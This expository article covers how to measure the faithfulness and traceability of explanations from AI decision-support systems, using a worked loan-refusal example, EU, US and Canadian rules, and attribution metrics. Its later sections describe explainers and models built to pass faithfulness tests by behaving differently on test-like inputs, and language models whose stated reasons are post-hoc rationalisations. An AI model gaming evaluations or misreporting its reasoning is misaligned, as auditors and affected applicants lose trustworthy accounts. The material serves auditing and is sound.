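# Measuring Explanation Quality and Traceability in AI Decision Support

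## What explanation quality and traceability mean

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, score or summary to use in making a decision. Banks use such systems on loan applications, hospitals on scans and employers on job applications. The system is usually expected to explain its recommendation, and the organisation using it is expected to keep records from which someone can later work out how the recommendation arose and who acted on it. Researchers, standards bodies and companies have proposed many ways to measure how well a system meets these expectations.

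Traceability is the ability to link an output to its inputs, its processing steps and the people responsible for it. Explanation quality has no settled definition, which is much of why it is hard to measure. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, list five philosophical theories that each define explanation differently. Causal realism defines it as a description of a chain of causes and effects, while the theory from cognitive science defines it as whatever a person needs to correct a faulty mental model. Of these two definitions, only the second requires a measure of quality to start from the reader.

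### A loan refusal and four questions about it

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan of €15,000. The bank's system takes in forty facts about her, including her income, her debts, the length of her credit history and her postcode. It estimates a 31% chance that she will fail to repay, compares this with the bank's limit of 20%, and recommends refusal. The screen shows two reasons, high debt relative to income and a short credit history. A loan officer reads the screen and confirms the refusal. The bank stores these events in an audit trail, which is the record of what led to the system's output and to the decision based on it. The bank also sends the applicant a letter with the same two reasons.

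Did the bank explain and document this refusal well? That could mean any of four things:

- **Is the explanation true of the model?** An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model did with this particular application. If the postcode did most of the work, the letter is unfaithful.
- **Does it make sense to the reader?** An explanation is plausible if a person finds it sensible or convincing, whether or not it is faithful.
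- **Can someone trace the output to its inputs?** This takes a record of the forty facts as they stood that day, where they came from, and which version of the model processed them.
- **Can someone trace it to a responsible person?** Here the record has to identify who confirmed the refusal, and on what authority.

It would be convenient if these went together, but a bank can manage any one of them and fail at the other three.

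The bank could replace its two reasons with a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its influence on the output. Even if all forty numbers were correct, the applicant could do nothing with them, and quite possibly the officer couldn't either. If the bank had since overwritten the income figure that the model read and had sent the refusal under a login shared by the whole department, the explanation would still be faithful, but the bank couldn't trace the decision to that figure or to the person who sent the refusal.

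A plausible but false explanation is more worrying, because nobody is likely to notice it. High debt relative to income is a reason people expect a bank to give. If the estimate actually depended on the postcode, the applicant may spend a year paying off debts and then get the same refusal. Sovrano and colleagues treat truth and explanatory quality as separate properties, and point out that wrong but high-quality explanations exist, especially in science. They adapt three criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: how many relevant aspects the information covers and in what detail, how clear it is, and how useful it is for producing further explanations. An explanation of the wrong model could do well on all three. This is a defensible way to define "explainability", but a high score doesn't show that the bank told the truth.

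A complete log may explain nothing. The bank could store every input, the model version, the estimate and the time, and a technician could rerun the case and get 31% again, without anyone learning why the figure was 31% and not 15%. Such a log also reveals little about what the people involved did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper on logging in high-risk uses of AI, argues that records of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors miss many of the failures that matter, such as unclear roles, poor delegation and oversight that nobody really exercised. In the loan case, the entry "confirmed, 14:02" looks the same whether the officer spent twenty minutes on the file or two seconds.

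Someone can be responsible for a decision even when everything else is missing. The officer's name is on the refusal, she had the authority to make it, and her manager will hold her accountable for it. But the bank kept no inputs, the letter cites "internal policy", and the officer confirmed the refusal because the screen was red. The applicant knows whom to ask, but the officer doesn't know why the application was refused.

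None of the four questions is about whether the refusal was right. If the bank's data put the applicant's income at half its true value, a faithful explanation will show that the model counted her low income against her. That is a good explanation of a bad decision, and it can be very useful to her because it gives her something to dispute.

### Validity, reliability and proxies

Any measure of these properties can be judged by the same standards as other instruments, including construct validity, the degree to which an instrument measures the property it is meant to measure. Suppose the bank asks its loan officers to rate each explanation from 1 to 5 and publishes the average as "explanation accuracy". Because the officers can't see inside the model, their ratings have almost no construct validity as a measure of accuracy, though they may measure plausibility well.

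Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. It is much easier to establish than validity, and easy to mistake for it. A program that counts the words in each refusal letter is perfectly reliable because it returns the same count every time, but word count is a poor measure of explanation quality. Validity does, however, require reliability. If two officers rating the same letters agree no more often than chance, their ratings can't be measuring any property of the letters.

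Most of the numbers in this field are proxies, which stand in for quantities that nobody can measure directly or easily. For example, the share of required log fields that the bank fills in is a proxy for whether an outsider could reconstruct the decision. A proxy is fine as long as it rises and falls with the real thing and someone has checked that it does. That relationship also has to hold once the proxy is in use. If the bank sets its staff a target of 100% of fields filled, they will fill them, with "n/a" if necessary, and the share of filled fields may no longer track whether an outsider could reconstruct the decision.

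One way to check whether a proposed measure captures faithfulness is to test it on a case with a known answer. An engineer can train a model that uses only the postcode, attach the letter about debt and credit history, and see whether the measure gives that letter a low score. Another way is to compare measures with each other. Two tests of faithfulness should agree fairly well on the same explanations, and both should agree less well with ratings of plausibility. If a "faithfulness" score follows people's ratings more closely than it follows other faithfulness tests, it probably isn't measuring faithfulness.

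### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed the best-known scheme for classifying evaluations of explanations. They complained that researchers tended to call a method interpretable because it looked interpretable to them. Their scheme has three levels of evidence, which differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is.

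The cheapest level, which they called functionally grounded, involves no participants. The researcher chooses a formal property as a proxy for explanation quality, such as the number of reasons an explanation contains, and computes it. Human-grounded evaluation involves people but simplifies the task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's recommendation from an application and an explanation, or work out what would have to change for the recommendation to flip. In application-grounded evaluation, the most expensive level, real users do their real job. For the loan system, loan officers would handle applications while the researcher records whether the explanations lead to better decisions.

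Doshi-Velez and Kim thought evaluation without human subjects was suitable when human studies had already validated the kind of model in question, when a method was too immature to justify a human study, or when experiments on people would be unethical. They expected human studies to show which formal proxies could be trusted. A study that only computes a formal property assumes, without testing it, that the property indicates a good explanation.

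The scheme remains useful, though it doesn't line up neatly with the four questions. Tests with real users on real tasks give the best evidence of whether an explanation helps people, but for faithfulness the ranking of the levels is nearly reversed. Loan officers doing their normal work can't tell that the postcode drove the estimate, while a test that alters the inputs and measures how the model's output changes needs no people. The scheme was also made for explanations, so it has no obvious place for an audit trail, where the natural test is to give the records to an outsider and ask what happened.

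### What the rules require

The law sometimes requires a lender to explain a refusal or keep a record of it. European Union and United States law do not specify how good the explanation and the record must be, or how to measure their quality. The rules describe these duties in words such as "meaningful", "appropriate" and "specific", and the only numbers they set are time periods.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, a class that includes the uses listed in its Annex III. Credit assessment is among them, as National Law Review notes. Four articles bear on the loan refusal:

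- Article 12, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose".
- Article 13 is addressed to the provider, the company that supplies the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the system must be "sufficiently transparent" for the deployer (here the bank) to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
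- Article 26 covers the deployer. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* includes competent human oversight, keeping logs for at least six months and informing people subject to AI-assisted decisions.
- Article 86 gives the applicant herself a right. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, she can obtain from the bank "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, if it significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

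None of these sets a score that an explanation must reach or a percentage of events that a log must contain. The six-month requirement covers only how long the bank keeps the log. Article 12 lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification systems, but not for credit systems. The required contents are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the system's accuracy, including the metrics, but on explanations they need only describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide relevant information. Under the wording quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a financial institution counts as having met the duty to monitor the system if it follows the internal governance rules of financial services law.

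Most of these rules do not apply yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems, including Articles 12, 13 and 26, to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right to an explanation formally applies already but has no practical effect yet. The European Commission gave the reason while the Omnibus was still a proposal, in a presentation circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). No system counts as high-risk until the article that classifies systems as high-risk applies, so Article 86 does not yet bind anyone. The adopted text has the same structure. It also exempts systems already in service when the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards,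 with a separate deadline of August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. A private bank that already runs a loan system and does not significantly change its design may never come under any of the four articles.

In the meantime, an applicant in the EU still has rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which already applies. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An algorithm had judged a woman too unreliable financially for a phone contract, and the company resisted her request for an explanation, citing trade secrets among other things. The EU's Court of Justice held that she had a genuine right to one, and that the company had to explain intelligibly the procedure and principles that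 actually produced her result. BEUC treats the ruling as a guide to Article 86 too, but BEUC advocates for consumers, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The GDPR right also concerns automated decisions, so the bank in the running example could argue that the right does not cover its refusal because a loan officer confirmed it. Whether the officer really decided anything would then be a legal question, which a record reading "confirmed, 14:02" is not enough to settle.

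If the EU does get a numerical measure, it will probably come through technical standards, whose late delivery was a main reason for the postponement. These standards are voluntary, but following them is a recognised way of showing compliance. Sovrano and colleagues, writing when the Act was still a proposal, wanted a metric for this purpose to capture risks to the people affected, work for every type of model, adapt to different audiences, be open to inspection and give results that others can reproduce. Reproducibility is hard to achieve with any measure based on personal judgement. Adapting to different audiences is hard to reconcile with a single number, because loan officers, applicants and inspectors need different things from an explanation.

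US law comes closer to requiring faithfulness. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must send an adverse action notice. The notice must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, said in the same 2023 guidance that lenders using complex models often cannot rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms. According to a CFPB circular that quotes the official commentary on Regulation B, disclosing the key factors behind the applicant's credit score is not enough either. If the postcode drove the refusal, a plausible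 letter about debt and credit history breaks the rule.

The demand has limits, however. According to the CFPB's *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" can be a sufficient reason without any indication of how long a history would have been enough. The rule also has no test for deciding which factors were the principal ones. When a model has forty interacting inputs, all of them "considered" in some sense, the ranking can depend on which attribution method the lender chooses. The rule does set a deadline, which Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives as 30 days, and the notice may offer the reasons on request instead of stating them. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting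 Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the regulator restated these duties for machine-learning models in a circular of May 2026, but they already apply under the statute and Regulation B, whatever the standing of any one circular.

Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), addresses explainability in its *Guideline E-23* on model risk, which is roughly the danger to a bank or insurer itself from relying on a faulty or misused model. After the consultation, OSFI added guidance on explainability at each stage of a model's life. According to its letter on the final text, also titled *OSFI's Guideline E-23*, the guideline applies in proportion to an institution's size, complexity and risk profile. Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy model risk management* describes the result as a principles-based framework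 for all types of models, with data lineage (the history of where data came from) among the updated topics. Such a framework leaves the institution to make much of the judgement about how much explanation is enough. The new version takes effect on 1 May 2027. Until then, an older E-23 applies to deposit-taking institutions such as banks, but not to insurers.

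## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The applicant can't tell from her refusal letter whether debt or the postcode drove the estimate. An engineer with access to the model can, at least in principle, find out by altering the application, running the model again, and comparing the new output with what the explanation implied. Most automated measures of faithfulness work this way. They differ in what they alter and in which results count in the explanation's favour, so an explanation can rank best on one measure and worst on another.

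To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the bank's model has three inputs instead of forty. A is the applicant's debt relative to her income, B is her monthly loan repayments, and C is the length of her credit history. The model returns a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means stronger support for refusal. Her application scores 0.90.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Two of the best-known measures apply to rationales. A rationale picks out a set of inputs as the important ones without giving them numbers, as the bank's letter does. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined both measures for models that classify text. Write s(x) for the score of the full input x, and R for the inputs that the rationale names. Comprehensiveness deletes the named inputs and records how far the score falls:

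comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Higher is better, because if the model relied on those inputs, its support for refusal should weaken without them. Sufficiency keeps the named inputs and deletes everything else:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Lower is better here, and a value near zero means that the named inputs produce almost the whole score on their own. DeYoung and colleagues offered the two measures as a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

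Infidelity applies to feature attributions and uses their numbers. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a forecast of how the score will change when the input changes:

infidelity = average over I of ( φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here, I is a random change to the input and φ is the list of attributions. The product φ · I multiplies each input's attribution by the amount of its change and adds up the results to predict the fall in the score. The term in square brackets is the actual fall. The measure squares the difference between the predicted and actual falls and averages over many changes, so lower is better and zero means perfect prediction. For example, if the attributions of the deleted inputs add up to 0.30, the score should fall by 0.30.

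The formula doesn't specify which changes to try. Yeh and colleagues list several options, including moving the input to a fixed or noisy baseline and replacing only a subset of features. They proved that several attribution methods are each optimal for a particular choice. The model's gradient is best for tiny changes to one input at a time. Occlusion, which deletes one input and records the drop, is best for single deletions. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all the orders in which inputs could be added to the calculation, are best for a certain weighting of group deletions. The choice of changes therefore partly determines which method scores best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out a similar problem with a simpler test that checks only whether the attributions add up to the total change in output, because methods designed to have that property pass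 trivially.

### One refusal, two verdicts

The engineer now deletes inputs from the application. The score is 0.85 without A and 0.60 without C. It is 0.60 with only A and 0.20 with only C. If the letter has room for only one reason, should it give A or C?

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "A" (debt relative to income) | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
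| "C" (short credit history) | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |

C scores higher on comprehensiveness and A scores higher on sufficiency. Both calculations are correct, and the results differ because B can substitute for A. Someone with heavy debts usually has heavy repayments too, so when the engineer deletes A, the model gets nearly the same information from B and the refusal score barely changes. This makes A look unimportant, but when she deletes everything except A, most of the refusal score remains. C has no substitute, so deleting it lowers the score more, even though C alone produces little of it.

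If the bank treats A and B as one factor, "debt", then debt scores 0.70 on comprehensiveness and 0.30 on sufficiency, better than credit history on both. Grouping them is sensible for a letter, since an applicant would regard the two inputs as one reason. But grouping is only guaranteed to resolve the conflict between the measures when it leaves two factors, because deleting one is then the same as keeping the other alone. With three or more factors, the measures can still disagree.

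Infidelity doesn't settle the matter, because it can rank the same two attributions differently depending on which inputs the engineer deletes. Suppose that deleting B alone leaves the score at 0.90. The first attribution gives A, B and C the values 0.05, 0 and 0.30, and the second gives them 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. If she deletes one input at a time, the first has an infidelity of 0 and the second has an infidelity of about 0.07. If she deletes A and B together, the score falls by 0.70. The second attribution predicts that fall exactly, while the first predicts a fall of 0.05 and has an infidelity of about 0.42.

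A paper can even get the direction of a score wrong. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity as 1 minus the relative change in output after the top features are deleted. Under this formula, deleting C gives 0.67 and deleting A gives 0.94, so the input that affects the output less gets the higher fidelity score. But the paper's text describes values near 1 as a sign that the deletion noticeably shifted the prediction. A bank that used the formula and followed this interpretation would choose the worst explanations, those whose top features affect the output least.

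### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four on-off features that scores 20 when all are on. Switching off a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They evaluate three attributions, using the two features with the highest values as the rationale for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

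| Attribution | Features in the rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different attribution best. The attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 equals the drop in score from deleting each feature on its own, yet its top two features alone support only 1 of the 20 points. The model behaves reasonably, since switching a feature off never raises its score. The proof doesn't establish how often the measures disagree on real models.

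Shanklin and colleagues then describe what such measures have in common. Each one combines three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to set against the original.
- **Assessment:** what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour at each comparison.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the assessments into one number, usually by a mean and sometimes by a correlation.

Comprehensiveness makes one comparison, between the full application and the application without the named inputs, and assesses the drop in score. Sufficiency compares the full application with the named inputs alone and assesses how much of the score remains. Infidelity makes many random comparisons, assesses the squared gap between forecast and result, and takes the mean. Eight existing measures have been rewritten in this form, each preserving its original ranking of explanations. Some differ in only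 one of the three choices. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), for instance, uses the same assessment as comprehensiveness but deletes the top-ranked features in stages and averages the drops.

On this account, the measures capture different quantities rather than giving noisy estimates of the same one. "C" could mean that the refusal depended on C, or that C was enough to produce it. In the loan example, dependence has more support than sufficiency, and the word "faithful" doesn't specify which is meant. If this is right, averaging the two scores would mix answers to different questions without canceling any error.

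I think that is largely convincing for these eight measures, but their selection does some of the work.

All of these measures evaluate an explanation using the model's scores on altered inputs. None of them examines the model's internal computation, so comparing their results can't reveal the deeper disagreement with someone who thinks an explanation should match that computation.

### What a loan notice can settle

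Disagreements like these have made some researchers doubt this kind of testing altogether. Shanklin and colleagues quote one claim that some of the measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and another that faithfulness may not be a sensible design goal, at least for one class of neural networks. They reply that the setting in which people use an explanation can justify some of the choices, even if no measure is right everywhere. Their test case is the adverse action notice, the US letter refusing credit, which must give the principal reasons for the refusal. They rely on the official interpretation of Regulation B, which still stands, although in 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 and 2023 circulars on complex algorithms.

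The procedure they examine comes from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied to patent it. It groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise as reasons. It then starts from an approved applicant's profile and switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values. Each factor's contribution is its average effect on the score over all possible switching orders. The notice lists the factors with the largest contributions.

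Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the bank refused an application instead of approving it, and is supposed to help the applicant see where she fell short. One of the official example methods also compares her with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure permits such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input. The argument is good but doesn't settle the legal question, because the other official example method uses the average of all applicants.

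Inputs that act together are harder to handle. In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to the case for refusal, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The bank's procedure splits the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would remove all 4 points. If the credit-use figure is a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

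Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would handle that case but fail where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each appears to have no effect. Debt and repayments in the three-input loan model behave in much the same way, which is why deleting A did so little.

Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice between these rankings open and postpone the questions of assessment and aggregation. They consider only refusals that the model and its threshold make without a loan officer. The reply to the sceptics therefore succeeds in part, because it shows that the choice of measure isn't arbitrary and gives an auditor specific things to ask a bank to defend. But it doesn't produce a single correct test, so the lender still has some freedom to choose the measure and may prefer reasons that are hard to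 contest.

### Checking against a known answer

Even a suitable measure needs to be tested. The most direct way is to use a model whose correct explanation is known in advance, such as the one that uses only the postcode. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built a collection of such cases, much like the small tests software engineers write for individual functions. Most of their models for tabular data are neural networks with weights set by hand, so they know exactly what each one computes. They used the models to test attribution methods, but the same models could test whether a measure gives the correct attribution a better score than a wrong one.

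Every method did well on a plain weighted sum. On models where one feature cancels another, errors ranged from 0.055 for a method that samples Shapley values to 0.470 for KernelSHAP, which fits a simple linear model instead. In a test that included inputs with no effect on the output, DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 when it should have had none. Lee and colleagues traced this to a popular software library that departed from the method's original design. Following that design reduced the error to zero. An auditor who only compared plausible-looking attributions would probably have missed the error.

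They also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, so a correct attribution has to point to that word. For a version that responded reliably, deleting words one at a time put all of the attribution on the trigger, while integrated gradients put about 4% there. Integrated gradients is a widely used method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. For a less reliable version, even the best method put only about 8% on the trigger. It isn't clear how much of that failure is due to the methods and how much to the model.

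Planted answers have two weaknesses. Results on hand-built models may not carry over to trained ones. Integrated gradients, for example, had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built cancellation model and 0.060 on a trained equivalent. The "correct" attributions also often depend on a choice by the researchers, as when Lee and colleagues derived theirs by setting inputs to a baseline value. The safest test is to include an input the model can't read at all, because that input deserves no credit under any definition of faithfulness.

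It also matters whether the known answer is about the image or the model. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, tested heatmaps on artificial mammograms from an existing dataset in which the location of every lesion was known. It counts the overlap between a heatmap and the lesion as plausibility, and treats fidelity to the model as a separate criterion. This separation is correct because a detector might have relied on something else in the image, and a heatmap centred on the lesion would then be wrong about the detector.

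Randomising the model takes less work and needs no known answer. The engineer scrambles the model's internal weights and explains the same application again. If the letter still cites debt and credit history, it wasn't describing the model. Researchers introduced this check for image explanations in 2018, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) includes a version that adds random noise to the model's layers and measures how much the attributions change. Scrambling can also test a measure of explanation quality, which should give an explanation of the real model a lower score when it is compared with the scrambled one. Passing the check proves little, however, because a method that turned the weights into arbitrary numbers would also produce different explanations after scrambling, without explaining anything.

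### Whether the measures agree with each other

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) is the classic study of agreement. It used one image classifier, 10,000 test images and four attribution methods, with an edge detector as a control. An edge detector traces outlines in the picture and ignores the classifier, so it can be faithful only by accident.

They first tested whether a measure ranks the methods the same way from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the ranking is identical for every image and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48 with the edge detector included, which made the rankings look more consistent, and 0.37 without it. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like the loan applicant, needs to assess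 one explanation, because the score for her letter may be mostly noise even if the average over thousands of cases is stable.

Small decisions about procedure had large effects. The measure that reached 0.48 when the researchers replaced deleted pixels with the average colour fell to 0.22 when they used random colours. The measures also agreed poorly with each other. The correlation between AOPC and a measure based on single-pixel changes ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. The worst result came when Tomsett and colleagues first deleted the pixels ranked least important, which should barely change the output if the explanation is good. The edge detector was among the top scorers on this test.

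They presented this only as a demonstration that measures can fail, based on one model and one dataset. More recent work has the same difficulty in other settings. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* scores explanations using two ways of altering the image, because earlier studies had found the results sensitive to that choice. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changes the strength of 116 features inside a language model and observes the effect. In its linear condition, the size of a feature's attribution had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of its effect. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

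An attribution can give some information about which inputs matter but none about whether they raise or lower the model's output. This would be a serious problem in a refusal letter, because the bank might tell an applicant that her long credit history counted against her when it had helped her. A measure based only on the size of an effect wouldn't catch the mistake.

Tomsett and colleagues advised developers to use several measures and investigate why their results differ. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that no single measure is enough across all tasks. Adding human ratings may also help. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, identified poor explanations better by combining measures with human ratings than by using individual measures alone.

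### Applicants who could not exist

Most of these measures delete inputs, but a loan model needs a number in every field, so a deleted input has to be replaced with another value. If the engineer sets debt to zero but leaves monthly repayments at €900, she creates an impossible applicant, unlike any in the model's training data. The score may then change because debt mattered or because the model behaves erratically on impossible inputs, and the measure can't distinguish between the two. Using the average debt instead of zero reduces the problem, but the combination may still be impossible.

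Very confident models cause the opposite problem. As *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* points out, deleting even an important input may barely change an output that is close to 0 or 1. Such high confidence is common in practice. For example, the classifier that Tomsett and colleagues tested was more than 99% confident on 59% of its images.

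*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a solution in its definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. The first, agreement, is the familiar requirement that the attribution predict what happens when someone alters the input. The second, validity, requires that the alterations be of a kind used in the model's training. A bank could meet the second condition by training its model on applications with fields blanked out at random, so that a missing debt figure is a normal input. This is a sensible standard for new models, but it is much less useful to an auditor examining a model that the bank trained years ago in the usual way.

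### Removing features and retraining

The older solution was to retrain the model after the deletion. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this method, "remove and retrain" (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tester deletes the inputs that an attribution method ranks highest throughout the training data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on data with the same gaps, a sharp drop in accuracy means that the deleted inputs were informative. The test behaved as intended on artificial data, but Hooker and colleagues noted that redundant inputs would defeat it. Here too, B could stand in for A, so accuracy might not fall until all the redundant inputs were deleted.

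In early ROAR tests, many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced this pattern in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* and blamed much of it on the test. In a loan model, for example, a steady job counts towards approval. For approved applicants it ranks as a top reason, so ROAR deletes it. For refused applicants it counts against the decision and ranks low, so it stays in the file. The retrained model can then learn that a visible steady job means refusal. Its accuracy stays high, so the attribution method scores badly even though its ranking was correct.

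Cai and colleagues propose reversing the procedure by keeping the top-ranked inputs, deleting the others, and measuring how much accuracy remains. They adjust only the final layer of the existing model, which saves time and keeps the test closer to the model being examined. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this was 100 times faster than full retraining. On three small image datasets, integrated gradients consistently performed best, as they had expected from theory.

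The researchers' reasoning is somewhat circular. They count the expected ranking as evidence for the new test, but when integrated gradients did little better than chance on a larger model called SwinT, they looked for the fault in the method rather than in the test. They do show how the method could fail, using the function (x₁ − x₂)² and explaining its value at (1, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0). The two inputs are equal all along the straight line between those points, so the function stays at zero and integrated gradients gives both inputs zero credit. Yet changing either input alone would move the output from 0 to 1. This example shows that the method can fail in this way, but it doesn't show that this happened on SwinT.

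ROAR is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing half of the pixels by its method's ranking cut a retrained model's accuracy to roughly 30%, well below the figure for rival methods, and presents this as evidence that the method finds the most important features. The criticisms of ROAR weaken this evidence. Besides the problem with negative attributions, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to how blurry an attribution map is.

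*Unifying VXAI* (2025) notes that retraining tests don't directly assess the explanation of a particular case. They can help a bank choose an attribution method, but they can't establish whether the letter explaining the loan applicant's refusal was true, and the retrained model isn't the one that refused her.

### Explainers built to mislead

The explanations discussed so far have been honest attempts to describe the model. A measure used in an audit must also be reliable when someone wants a good score for a false explanation.

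A tester can easily catch a crude lie, but only if she has access to the model and runs the test herself. If the bank's model uses only the postcode and the letter cites debt and credit history, deleting those two inputs doesn't change the model's output, so comprehensiveness is zero. Reading the model's internals doesn't protect against deception either. DeYoung and colleagues cite work from 2020 on attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly a language model draws on each word, which found that developers can easily train these weights so that they mislead people.

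A subtler problem arises when an explainer is optimised for the measure used to judge it. Cai and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which researchers optimised the deletion score directly, by searching for the order of deletions that changed the output most. The resulting orders scored very well without reflecting how the model normally behaves. This can happen without any dishonesty. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* openly optimises its attributions for curves that track the model's score as features are added and removed, then evaluates them with the same kind of curve. It varies the alterations, which is a reasonable precaution, but a high score on a measure that served as the target is weak evidence. Stability scores are even easier to inflate. Yeh and colleagues showed that an explanation that never changes gets the best possible score for staying the same when the input changes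 slightly, so a bank could get that score by sending everyone the same letter.

The hardest case is a model designed to pass the tests. Suppose the bank's system uses the postcode when an application looks natural, but switches to debt and credit history when it doesn't, as with the half-empty applications that deletion tests produce. The false letter would then score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Retraining wouldn't expose the switch, since it replaces the model. An auditor would do better to change only the postcode, to one where the applicant could plausibly live, and see whether the system still refuses the application. She should also compare the results with the bank's logged decisions to make sure she is testing the model that handles real applications.

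## Testing the reasons a language model gives in words

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a large language model, which reads the whole application and writes a recommendation followed by a paragraph of reasons. According to the paragraph, the applicant's debts are high for her income, her credit history is short, and a longer history would have strengthened her case.

That explanation makes at least four claims: debt counted against her, credit history did too, a longer history would have helped, and, by omission, none of the other thirty-eight facts mattered much. The measures for rationales and attributions don't apply directly to such prose, because comprehensiveness requires a list of inputs to delete and infidelity requires a number for each input. Someone would first have to convert the paragraph into a list or a set of numbers, and would probably lose the claim about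 a longer history.

A bigger difficulty is that a language model generates its reasons as it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe the process that produced the recommendation. They may be post-rationalisations, reasons added to an answer that the model reached in some other way. An attribution method, by contrast, calculates its numbers from the model by a fixed formula.

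Sun distinguishes free-text explanations of an answer from chain-of-thought reasoning, which a model writes step by step before it answers. Writing the reasoning first doesn't rule out post-rationalisation. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut short or corrupted the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) cites work on models' internal activity which found that the models often settled on an answer early and then kept writing.

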